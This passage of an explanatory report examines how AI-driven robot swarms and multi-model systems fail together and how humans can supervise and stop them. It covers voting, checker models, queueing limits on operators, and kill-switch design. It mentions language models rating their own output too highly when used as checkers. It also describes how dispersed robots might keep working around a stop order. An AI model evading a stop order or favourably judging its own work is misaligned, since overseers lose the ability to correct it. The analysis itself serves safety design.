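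Changing the model made more difference than changing the architecture. In the tests where a robot dropped out, the same local-planning system completed 11% of tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 33% with DeepSeek-V3 and 62% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Switching from central to local planning with GPT-4o gained only four percentage points. A much smaller model that Yu and colleagues had trained on about 30,000 examples of such work completed 79% of tasks with local planning. The study did not test this model with a central planner, so it does not show which architecture suits it better. All the general-purpose models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might change the ranking.

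Combining central and local planning may work better than either alone. Li and colleagues cite an earlier comparison on warehouse tasks in which, for teams of more than a handful of robots, a language model coordinating one model per robot did better than purely central or purely local arrangements.

Li and colleagues ran an experiment on unfamiliar layouts, comparing their foraging robots, which ask a language model where to search next, with an older controller. They tuned the older controller's seven settings with a genetic algorithm, which improves settings over many simulated generations. The tuning was for six robots in an 8-metre arena, with objects in clusters of uneven size. The team then tested both controllers in 36 combinations of team size, arena size and layout, with ten 20-minute trials of each.

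The robots with the language model collected more objects in 33 of the 36 combinations. On average, they collected 142% more when the objects lay in four equal clusters, 49% more with uneven clusters, and 19% more when the objects were scattered at random. Returning to a good spot is more useful when objects are clustered, and the language model chose when to return. The older controller did better only in the largest arena with scattered objects, and by no more than 7%.

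The language model's lead is weaker evidence of adaptability than it appears, because part of it has another cause. The model's three losses all came in the largest arena, so it also won in the setting for which the older controller had been tuned. It had options that the older controller lacked, such as returning to the site of its last find after an unsuccessful search. A cleaner test of adaptability would measure how far each controller's performance drops outside familiar conditions. The language model's practical advantage is clearer, because it needed no tuning. Tuning the older controller took 600 hours of simulated running for one setting and would have taken about 21,600 for all 36.

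Both controllers were decentralised, and every robot with a language model queried the same one, GPT-5 mini. The experiment therefore cannot show whether central or local control adapts better, or whether several models adapt better than one. No robots failed during the trials. The language model was almost always available, with only 3 of 53,189 calls falling back on the older program, so the trials show little about how well the robots would forage after losing their link to it.

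### How errors grow among software agents

Software agents are easier to compare than robots. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. The tasks included web research, financial analysis, office work, programming and a planning game. There were five arrangements. In the single-agent arrangement, one agent worked alone. In the central one, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results. In the decentralised one, agents debated with one another. The hybrid combined an orchestrator with some direct exchanges between agents. In the independent one, agents worked in parallel without communicating, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them.

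The study's error growth factor estimates how much extra work came from failures of coordination, judging by the text in the agents' logs. It was 17.2 for the independent agents and 7.8 for the decentralised agents. These figures do not show how many times as many mistakes a group made in its final results. The last column below compares failed tasks instead, using the study's average success rates.

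| Arrangement | Error growth in the logs | Tasks completed | Failed tasks relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Central | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |

Kim and colleagues estimate that failed tasks increased by a factor of roughly 1.1 to 1.3, and the differences in their averages are even smaller for every arrangement except the independent one. The decentralised agents completed slightly more tasks than the central ones, even though errors grew by a larger factor in their logs. After the statistical analysis accounted for other features of the arrangements, error growth alone did not reliably predict success.

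The type of task mattered much more. Central coordination raised the average score on financial analysis by 81%, because separate agents could study news, company filings and operations at the same time. It lowered the score by 50% on the planning game, where each step depends on the one before, and every other group arrangement also did worse there than a single agent. Adding agents tended to lower scores on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

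A flood survey resembles the financial task, since drones can photograph different fields at the same time, and building a sandwich layer by layer is closer to the planning game. The comparison is limited because Kim and colleagues tested no robots, and they name physical tasks as a gap in their work. Their agents could not break down, lose a radio link or block a corridor. One software agent can also do a whole task alone if it has enough time, but one drone cannot cover twenty fields before dark, so a survey may need a group even where a group is less efficient.

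The experiment also held total computation fixed, so each agent had less as the group grew, whereas a robot that joins a swarm usually brings its own processor. However, robots' reports are often harder to check. An orchestrator can check a figure in a financial report against the filing it came from, but to check a drone's report of a flooded bridge, it may have to send another drone.

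## Using different models to avoid shared errors

The main argument for a multi-model design is that a condition that misleads one model may not mislead the others. If low sun makes one drone's model mistake floodwater on a bridge for dry road, a second drone running a copy of that model will probably make the same mistake, so it cannot reliably check the first drone's report. A separately trained model may have learned to recognise water by other features and get the answer right.

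Using different models can benefit a group even if the models' answers are never compared. Suppose 21 survey drones carry the same model, and some condition stops that model, and so all 21 drones, 1% of the time. If seven drones carry each of three models, and each model fails independently 1% of the time, all 21 stop together only one time in a million (0.01³), but at least one set of seven is stopped about 3% of the time. A survey that needs 14 drones then has too few 0.03% of the time instead of 1%, while a survey that needs 15 has too few about 3% of the time instead of 1%. The average number of working drones is the same with one model or three.

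Making each decision more reliable is harder, because several models have to judge the same thing and the system needs a rule for combining their answers.

### Taking a vote

In a majority vote, three models judge the same image and the system accepts the answer that at least two of them give. Suppose the question is whether a bridge is flooded, and each model is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that two or all three are wrong is

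3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

The vote is therefore wrong about 0.7% of the time, a seventh as often as one model.

Now suppose that 30% of each model's errors happen in conditions that mislead all three. Those conditions occur 1.5% of the time (0.3 × 0.05). In the remaining 98.5%, each model is wrong independently with probability *q* = 0.035 / 0.985 = 0.0355. The chance of a wrong majority becomes

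0.015 + 0.985 × [3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³] = 0.0186

or about 1.9%. The vote still beats a single model, but most of the remaining errors are shared, so extra models barely help. Five models would be wrong 1.5% of the time, compared with 0.12% if their errors were independent.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best model in the group. If one model is wrong 2% of the time and two others are each wrong 15% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, even if their errors are independent. In that case, the system should use the best model alone.

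A vote among models is safer when the question has more than two possible answers, because the models can be wrong in different ways. If three models identify an object as a car, a boat and a roof, there is no majority, so the system can detect an error.

Three models need about three times the computing power of one. If they run on separate processors, the system has to wait only until two agree. On one small processor, they run in turn. Yu and colleagues measured 11 to 13 seconds per language-model call, so a vote among three models would take more than half a minute.

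### Having one model check another

A cheaper arrangement uses two models, one to propose a plan and the other to look for mistakes in it. Suppose the planner makes a mistake in 5% of its plans and the checker misses 10% of mistakes. If the two are independent, 0.5% of plans are wrong and get through. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an analysis of AI models that write and test software, gives a more general formula:

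*P*(escape) = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

Here *b* is the chance that the first model makes a mistake in a given situation, and *t* is the chance that the checker misses it. E is the average over all situations, and Cov, the covariance, measures how much *b* and *t* rise and fall together.

Suppose the light is good 90% of the time. The planner then makes mistakes in 2% of plans, and the checker misses 5% of them. In glare, the other 10% of the time, these figures rise to 32% and 55%. The averages are still 5% and 10%, but the share of plans that are wrong and get through is

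0.9 × 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.32 × 0.55 = 0.0185

That is nearly four times the 0.5% estimated from the averages. Ghanem proposes measuring the difference by testing the checker on the planner's own mistakes and on mistakes from other sources. In this example, the checker would miss 37% of the planner's mistakes but only 10% of the others.

A copy of the planner is likely to be a poor checker. Ghanem cites work by Panickssery and colleagues showing that language models recognise their own writing and rate it more highly than people do. An ordinary program has no such bias, but it checks only what someone wrote it to check.

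Checking also delays every plan, and each rejection starts another round of planning. If the checker wrongly rejects 4% of sound plans, it raises 38 false alarms per 1,000 plans. It would catch 45 mistakes in the same 1,000 plans if the models were independent. A stricter checker would catch more mistakes but raise more false alarms.

When two models disagree, there is no majority, so the designer has to decide which one to trust. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes a self-driving golf cart that measured distance with both a laser scanner and a stereo camera. The cart relied on the laser and used the camera as a check.

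Different sensors protect against faults that different models cannot fix, such as a dirty lens on the only camera. In laboratory tests, the cart's image-recognition model often mistook a car printed on a white panel for a bed. A laser can measure the distance to the panel without recognising the picture, although the cart's laser had trouble with obstacles in the camera's blind spot.

### Passing disagreements to a person

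The system can ask a person whenever the models disagree, instead of accepting the majority's answer. The table uses the same three models as before, each wrong 5% of the time about whether a bridge is flooded.

| Outcome | Independent errors | 30% of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 85.7% | 88.4% |
| Two right, one wrong | 13.5% | 9.8% |
| One right, two wrong | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| All three wrong | 0.01% | 1.5% |

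If the models' errors are independent, the person has to review about 14 of every 100 images, and the vote would have settled 95% of those correctly. In return, an error goes undetected only about once in 8,000 images. If the models share errors, the person reviews about 10 of every 100 images, but an error goes undetected about once in 67. Fewer disagreements can therefore mean that the models have become more alike rather than more accurate.

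Using different models helps only if they judge independently. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn of "conformity bias", in which AI agents reinforce one another's errors instead of evaluating independently. Each model should therefore answer before it receives the others' answers. Ghanem similarly argues that people are no longer independent of a machine once they have read its verdict.

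The system also needs something safe to do while it waits for a person to decide. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe two systems from the 1980s that each ran two different programs. On the Airbus A310, the control system for the wing's slats and flaps disconnected itself if the programs' outputs stayed too far apart, and the crew could still land safely. On railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. A survey drone with rotors can hover while it waits, but a fixed-wing drone needs a holding pattern that is safe whichever model is right.

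### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Those systems were early uses of N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the output that the majority produce. The expected gain in reliability depended on the programs failing independently, and in 1986 Knight and Leveson published a large experiment that tested this assumption.

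Students at two universities, without discussing the work with one another, wrote 27 programs to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After passing 200 trial cases, each program went through a million random tests. The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9% of tests.

But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, the formula that Knight and Leveson used would predict about 126 such tests. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. Programmers at different universities made the same mistakes, some of which came from the same gap in understanding. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers.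 About half of all faults involved more than one program.

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson responded that critics had misdescribed their work. They had concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Bloomfield and colleagues, using data from Knight and from a large programming competition, report that adding a second, different program still cuts the chance of failure by a factor of 10 to 100 on average.

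Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish whether the most critical programs fail independently. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 decisions. If their failures were independent, both would fail on the same decision once in 10 billion, and confirming that rate would take tens of billions of tests.

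### Shared errors among language models

AI has made it easy to repeat the experiment. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents built on 23 models. They requested 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 passed the initial screening. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

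Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of that difference comes from one very poor program that failed 10,469 times, without which the average for single programs would be 173. Voting was good at removing one program's unusual errors, but it could not remove errors that most of the group shared. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times because two of their members shared a mistake and outvoted the third.

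Ron and colleagues also traced some failures to an ambiguity in the specification, although Knight and Leveson had revised it carefully and considered it sound. Using different models cannot reliably fix a flawed instruction. If an orchestrator sends every drone to the wrong bridge, three different models may correctly agree that the bridge is dry without detecting the mistake.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had 12 models write programs for 224 problems, then compared the gain from voting among programs with the gain expected if the programs failed independently. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the expected gain when the programs came from at least two models, and 24% when they all came from one. Varying the prompts hardly mattered, which suggests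 that giving copies of one model different instructions is a poor substitute for using different models. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed. This is discouraging because robots most need a reliable check on their decisions in unusual conditions.

No combination beat the best single model. The most reliable pair solved 97% of the problems that counted, while the better model of that pair solved 98% by itself. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly reports that, on exam-style questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model alone was right 90.5% of the time. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one. The study attributes the result to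 shared errors, though giving weaker models an equal vote would also have lowered the vote's accuracy.

Models bought from different companies can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models with no publicly known link, one from Google and one from the AI company Writer. On questions that both got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

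The evidence conflicts on whether better models share more errors, but the studies measured different things. In the 2025 study, more accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often when both were wrong. This may be because accurate models miss only the most misleading questions, which may have one especially tempting wrong answer. Nogueira and colleagues looked at whether models' programs failed the same tests, and found that stronger models had more distinctive patterns of failure.

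A model's confidence is not a reliable warning of error either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), models from OpenAI and Anthropic were often highly consistent in the wrong answers they shared. The sample had only 46 questions, and one of the comparisons was not statistically significant.

### Which differences help

A designer who wants models that fail separately needs a way to choose them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, September 2026) compared two measures of difference among 38 models. Each model answered each of 100 open-ended prompts 50 times. One measure compared what the answers meant, and the other compared their text patterns by compressing them.

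Compression shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns, so two answers with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. If *C* is the compressed length and *xy* is the two answers joined, the distance between them is

*D* = [*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))] / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

Two answers that compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and 180 bytes together have a distance of (180 − 100) / 120 = 0.67. Tieman and Markou then shuffled the bytes of each answer and measured again. This let them remove the part of the distance due to which characters the answers used and keep the part due to the order of those characters.

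Pairs of models whose text patterns differed more gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten unrelated sets of test questions, even after allowing for accuracy and meaning. The average correlation between difference in text patterns and shared error was modest, at −0.22. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared error fell from 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar text patterns to 0.086 among those with the most different. Shared error was almost the same however much the pairs differed in meaning, with 0.141 at one extreme and 0.139 at the other.

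The measure could help a designer shortlist models without knowing how companies trained them. But even the most different pairs failed together more often than they would by chance. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing such pairs makes a vote or a checker more reliable, and they studied only text, so the measure may not work for models that interpret camera images.

Models can also differ because they were trained on different data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) separates errors caused by chance in training from errors caused by gaps in the data. Retraining on the same data can help with the first kind but not the second. If a share *p* of images contains some rare feature, the chance that a training set of *n* images has no example of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

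Suppose one image in 10,000 shows a person under a foil blanket, and a model can learn to recognise this from one example. A set of 10,000 images has a 37% chance of containing no examples, in which case every model trained on it will miss the person. If three models each have their own 10,000 images, the chance that all three lack an example falls to 5%. But the chance that at least two lack one is 31%, and a majority vote would then miss the person. One model trained on all 30,000 images has only a 5% chance of lacking an example. For this kind of gap, pooling the data is much better than dividing it among models that vote.

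The search team could instead respond whenever any one of the three models reports a person. That also brings the figure down to 5%, but the team then has to respond to every model's false alarms. If each model independently raises a false alarm on 5% of empty images, the team will investigate 14% of those images.

### How much agreement is too much

Researchers use "monoculture" to mean reliance on models so alike that they fail on the same inputs. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the amount of monoculture a study finds depends on its baseline and on which models and questions it includes.

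Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of questions (0.1 × 0.1). But if half the questions are so easy that neither model ever fails, and each fails on 20% of the rest, both will be wrong on 2% of all questions (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2). That is twice the rate for independent errors, even though only the difficulty of the questions connects the models' failures.

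When Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the baseline, much of the apparent excess agreement in the data from the 2025 study disappeared, and some pairs seemed to agree slightly less than expected. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so questions that all the models get wrong because of a shared weakness just look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, these seemed unrelated, and the connection appeared only after they added models from other companies. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any amount of agreement.

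The objection does not change the risk to a group of robots. If three models are all wrong about a bridge 1.5% of the time, the vote will be wrong at least that often, whatever the reason. But the reason affects what a designer should do about it. If glare hides the water from any camera, a fourth vision model will not help, and the money would be better spent on another kind of sensor. If the models share a gap in their training, a model trained on different images might help. The choice of test questions also matters, because a low rate of shared error on exam questions does not establish how often vision models fail together over floodwater.

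### The single best model as a weakness in weapons

An opponent may deliberately look for errors that many weapons share. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, observe that there is often only one "best" model for a given set of data, and argue that it becomes "a predictable single point of failure" if everyone adopts it. When many weapons carry copies of the model, its failure is a common-cause failure. Adapting a public model for military use may not remove the weakness, because the adaptation changes only a small part of the network.

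Feldman and colleagues recommend developing several different models for the same task and regularly revising or rebuilding them, so that an opponent who captures one system cannot rely on what they learn from it. They expect commercial and academic developers to neglect this because those developers compete on performance rather than resistance to attack.

Their argument also shows a limit of the voting calculation. The 1.9% figure holds only if the conditions that mislead all three models occur by chance 1.5% of the time. An opponent who discovered those conditions would try to create them. If they occurred 20% of the time, the vote would be wrong at least 20% of the time, no matter how well it had done in random tests.

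The paper contains no experiment, and the studies that measured shared error among language models used exam questions and programming problems, not armed systems. The public accounts of the Florida and California demonstrations report no test of shared errors. The closest evidence is the interceptor task from 1986 and its 2026 rerun, in which programs processed random numbers representing radar reflections. Those results support the general concern about shared errors but give no error rate for any weapon.

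Rebuilding models regularly, as Feldman and colleagues recommend, can create shared errors. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a neural network that classified computer traffic as normal or hostile, and its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%. But it now misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test items that it had previously got right. If a second model already misclassified some of those items, both models would now fail on them, even though the retrained model was better on average. A designer who replaces one model in a group therefore has to measure again how often the models all fail together.

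## How many machines one person can supervise

Passing doubtful cases to a human supervisor helps only if the supervisor has time to judge them. The architecture affects how long that takes, because it determines what the supervisor sees.

A central controller gives the supervisor one joint plan to approve. For 20 drones surveying 60 flooded fields, that may be a single map, with a new one whenever the plan changes. The number of approvals depends on how often conditions change, not on the number of drones, although a larger plan takes longer to check properly.

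Robots with local controllers can instead send requests to the supervisor, such as whether to count a submerged track as a road, so more robots mean more requests. The supervisor can also watch the whole group rather than individual robots and step in when its behaviour looks wrong. In *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), a person marks areas of interest on a tablet, and the robots spread out so that the time they spend in each place approaches the requested pattern. Marking an area takes as long for 50 robots as for five. The team planned to test how much mental effort this requires but had not yet done so.

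Layered control combines these jobs. *GURU* (2026) describes a design for teams of aircraft in which a person sets the aim and limits, deals with exceptions and authorises actions, while each aircraft handles its own movement and coordination.

### Fan-out and the queue for attention

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, gave a simple formula for fan-out. Let *NT* be the time a robot can work acceptably without attention, and *IE* the time a person needs to attend to it. Then

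*FO* = *NT* / *IE* + 1

If a robot works alone for 100 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help, the fan-out is 6. While the person helps one robot, the other five keep working.

The formula assumes that each robot needs help just as the person finishes with another. It also treats both times as fixed, but Olsen and Goodrich warned that robots need help sooner in more difficult surroundings, and that attending to each one takes longer as the group grows, because the person has to remember what every robot was doing. Some tasks also don't have enough work for extra robots, even when the supervisor has time to manage them. A designer can raise the fan-out just by slowing the robots down, so that they take longer to reach an obstacle.

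Suppose 40 survey robots each send an operator a question every ten minutes, and each question takes 20 seconds to answer. Answering them all would take 800 seconds out of every 600, or 133% of one person's time. One person could handle at most 30 robots (600 / 20), with no pauses. The fan-out formula gives the same answer, because each robot works alone for 580 of every 600 seconds, and 580 / 20 + 1 = 30.

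If the robots stop while they wait for an answer, adding ten robots to a team of 30 gets no more work done. The supervisor can restart one robot every 20 seconds, and each then works for 580 seconds, so on average no more than 29 are working with either team size.

Questions rarely arrive at convenient intervals, so queues form well below the ceiling. If they arrive at random and each takes *s* seconds to answer, the average wait before the supervisor starts on one is

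*W* = ρ*s* / (2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of the supervisor's time that the questions take up.

| Robots | Share of the supervisor's time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 10 seconds |
| 24 | 80% | 40 seconds |
| 27 | 90% | 90 seconds |
| 29 | 97% | 290 seconds |

The longest waits are somewhat overstated if robots stop while waiting, because a stopped robot generates no new requests for help. But it is optimistic to assume that requests arrive at random when the robots run copies of one model. If glare causes 27 copies to fail at once, all 27 robots need help at the same time, and the last one waits more than eight minutes. Separately trained models might spread these requests out, though disagreements between the models would add new ones.

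Robots also wait because the supervisor has to notice a problem and work out what is happening. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) found that including waiting times cut the predicted capacity by up to 67% in a simulation of independent drones, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. Even when operators handled only exceptions, predicted capacity fell by 36%. Cuts of that size would lower the ceiling of 30 survey robots to between 10 and 19.

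### What operators lose track of

Experiments with small fleets give similar numbers. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) asked six experienced pilots to inspect simulated buildings with 5, 10 and 15 drones. The drones flew themselves, and the pilots stepped in to handle problems such as failed satellite positioning. The team calculated a fan-out of 10.6 but called it an upper bound, because delays and faults would take up more of a pilot's time outside a simulator.

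The team paused each session three times, hid the display and asked the pilots what was happening. On a scale from 0 to 1, their awareness of the drones' status fell from 0.86 with five drones to 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen. Their awareness of overall progress fell only from 0.76 to 0.70. With fifteen drones, several pilots stopped trying to improve the routes and mostly responded to alerts.

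The larger fleets still covered more of the 532 inspection points: about 480 with fifteen drones, 380 with ten and 200 with five. Each drone covered fewer points in the largest fleet, but that may be partly because few points were left to cover. Fifteen drones would be the best choice on output alone, but pilots knew much less about what each drone was doing in a fleet of that size.

Supervising a swarm does not always feel easier when the swarm shrinks. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which 34 people watched short clips of simulated drones and had to name the colour of one that disappeared. When the number of drones had just fallen slightly, people generally reported as much effort as when it had stayed the same, or more. This effect disappeared when the number changed by a larger amount, but some participants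 found the larger changes stressful. A supervisor whose robots fail one by one may therefore stay under strain for a while. The test covered only monitoring, much of which software can do. Hunt and colleagues consider it impractical to set one manageable size for all swarms.

Neither experiment used a language-model planner. Such a planner might shorten each interaction by accepting spoken orders, but the supervisor would also need time to check that its plan matched the orders. The Pentagon has not yet published workload results from its orchestrator challenge.

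### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA's OFFSET programme, which ran field exercises with large groups of ground robots and drones, far exceeded these numbers. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can.

Their evidence comes from the final exercise, in November 2021, at an army training site in Kentucky built to resemble a town. The robots searched for printed tags that stood for people, hazards and information. One commander, wearing a virtual-reality headset in a room with no view of the robots, started plans the team had already prepared and gave orders, such as to survey a particular building. In the Oregon State University interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback choosing plays. Central software could pick suitable robots for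 each order, and the robots planned their own routes. Because this was layered control, the results do not show that one person can supervise a swarm with no central control.

The team estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise, and counted a score of 60 or more out of 100 as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates from 12 shifts, 377, or about 3%, reached that level, many of them close together. On 16 November, when visitors were watching and the team wanted as many robots as possible in action, 16% of the estimates from the first 35 minutes showed overload. The longest continuous overload that day lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds.

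By the fan-out formula, if each of 100 robots needed 20 seconds of individual attention, each would have to work alone for 33 minutes, but the drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. The commander could manage because one order covered many robots, nearly 60 in one case. Drones with low batteries could also call in their own replacements, and other staff changed the batteries. The advantage disappeared when a commander had to choose robots one at a time. One commander described feeling "red lined" when a series of orders required this.

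The headline figure needs qualification. Only two people served as commanders, and both had helped develop the system. Four of the 12 shifts used only simulated robots. On 16 November the team had 91 real vehicles, and it sent out more than 100 only after adding 30 simulated ones. The shift with the most real vehicles, 140, had two commanders. According to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), another OFFSET team used the final exercise to test whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

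The workload estimates also have weaknesses. One commander rated visual workload the largest part of the job, but the headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues took their visual estimates from an existing model of a different supervision task. Stress probably pushed the estimates of physical workload too high. More importantly, the study measured the commanders' workload but not how many faulty robots they overlooked.

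### How supervision becomes nominal

A person can be officially in charge of a group and still have little chance of correcting it. One cause is over-trust. Olsen and Goodrich noted that people who distrust a robot step in sooner, which lowers its measured neglect time. Over-trust should raise neglect time, which makes the fan-out look higher even if the robot makes just as many mistakes.

A central planner whose plans are usually sound encourages over-trust, and a supervisor who has approved 50 good plans may barely look at the next. With local controllers, the danger is false confirmation, because a supervisor who sees 20 copies of one model classify a road as dry may take this for 20 independent judgements. A group that coordinates by simple local rules can also look orderly when it is searching the wrong area.

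Lack of time has a similar effect. A supervisor who gets one minute to approve a plan for 60 fields has one second per field. When 40 robots send queries, the supervisor can keep up only by spending 15 seconds on each instead of 20. If the robots go ahead whenever an answer is late, a human meant to be in the loop is at best on the loop. A supervisor who watches only the group's overall pattern may notice a problem after many robots have already acted on it.

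The supervisor may also depend on a summary written by the system they supervise. Some summary is unavoidable, and Adams argues in the interview that showing people everything overloads them. But if a central planner wrongly records a field as surveyed, the supervisor's map will show the same error. Local controllers provide separate reports that a person could compare, unless software merges them first and hides the disagreements.

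*Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team of underground search robots designed for very little human involvement. At the first field event, the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported the wrong type of object or the wrong location. The designers then gave the supervisor more control.

A flood-survey team could make this kind of check routine by sending a random sample of original photographs straight to the supervisor, without passing them through the planner. If 6 of 60 photographs show the wrong field, checking five at random will reveal at least one error 42% of the time, and checking 20 will do so 92% of the time. Checking 20 photographs at 20 seconds each takes nearly seven minutes, so the team has to allow for this work when deciding how many robots one person can supervise.

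### Losing contact and stopping the group

No supervisor can correct a robot that is out of contact, so someone has to decide in advance what it will do. In the *FleetScape* simulation, drones could hold their position or return home after a critical problem such as the loss of satellite positioning. In the OFFSET exercise, drones flew back to the launch area after finishing an order, and ground robots waited where they were. A survey robot that loses its link can reasonably finish a route a person has approved, but it should not start anything that needs new approval. An armed drone that needs approval for each target must not attack without it.

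Olsen and Goodrich compare communication delay to neglect, because in both cases the robot has to operate without human input. During the OFFSET exercise, position reports at one point arrived at least 30 seconds late, and a commander who kept giving orders recalled, "We were flying blind." A drone moving at 10 metres per second travels 300 metres in 30 seconds.

A supervisor can stop a centrally controlled group by giving one order to one machine, provided that each robot does something safe when its instructions stop. In a dispersed group, the order has to reach every robot. If each of 20 robots has a 95% chance of receiving a broadcast, all 20 will receive it only 36% of the time. Three broadcasts with independent chances of success would raise that above 99%, but repeating the broadcast does not help if a hill is blocking the signal to a robot.

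The features that help a dispersed group survive failures can also make it harder to stop. If only ten of twenty robots obey a stop order, the other ten may treat them as broken and take over their tasks by auction. If the leader of a self-organising group is stopped, another robot may replace it. The order therefore has to cancel the task as well as halt the robots, and the supervisor needs to see which robots have confirmed it.

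Permission that expires is more dependable. Suppose each robot may continue only if it has received a renewal from the supervisor in the past 60 seconds. The supervisor can then stop the group by withholding renewals, and even a robot that is out of contact will stop within a minute. But any radio failure longer than a minute also stops the survey. Robots must not be able to issue renewals to one another, or a group that has lost its supervisor could keep operating.

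### Whether supervising a swarm is meaningful human control

With weapons, the dispute is over whether a person supervising a whole swarm has enough control over the use of force. Many governments and campaigners call sufficient control "meaningful human control". Kayser and Pletsch take this to mean that users understand what could trigger the weapon, know enough about the surroundings to predict its effects, and can limit where, for how long and against what kinds of target it operates. They would prohibit weapons that cannot meet these conditions, and they list swarms among the developments that make human control harder to maintain.

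Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, makes the military case for directing weapons by intent. Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US policy on these weapons. The policy requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force but not a human in the loop. In one example, a commander authorises force and an operator launches a missile, which then finds its own target. Nobody can overrule the missile after launch, but an accountable person has already made an informed decision. Horowitz argues that forces need such weapons because communications may fail in war, and that "meaningful human control" implies closer supervision than many existing guided weapons receive.

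Critics reply that a decision made beforehand may not be enough. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* asks whether control is meaningful if the supervisor of a drone fleet cannot intervene in real time, or approves a neural network's choice without being able to understand its reasoning. A swarm may also operate for longer than a missile. Twenty drones might search a district for two hours, and civilians could enter after the commander has authorised the mission. Kayser and Pletsch accept that older air-defence guns raise fewer concerns, because they stay in one place, close to their users, and fire at simple targets. A mobile swarm may have none of these features.

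Horowitz accepts part of this point and expects an autonomous tank to need more human oversight and a narrower mission than a weapon used in simpler surroundings with fewer kinds of objects.

DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, points out that "human in the loop" sets no minimum level of involvement. A pilot who calls plays for a group of drones could be in the loop or on it, depending on the decision. A former NATO secretary general considers a person out of the loop if they give only the initial order. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, agrees with Horowitz that the Pentagon should stop using these labels, but wants it to adopt meaningful human control as its standard. DiNapoli argues that the Pentagon already applies such a standard in a disjointed form.

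According to the evidence on workload, one person cannot separately judge what each of 100 robots is doing, so a rule that required this would exclude large swarms. For the same reason, a commander cannot be relied on to catch one drone's mistake after launch. The commander therefore has to control a large swarm mainly by setting limits before launch that every drone obeys even without a communications link. Those limits are easier to choose with a central plan, which gives the commander particular actions to judge, than with emergent coordination, where individual actions are hard to predict. If every drone runs the same model, the commander has only one model to understand, but any mistake about what triggers it applies to the whole swarm.

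## Who commands the models and who supplies them

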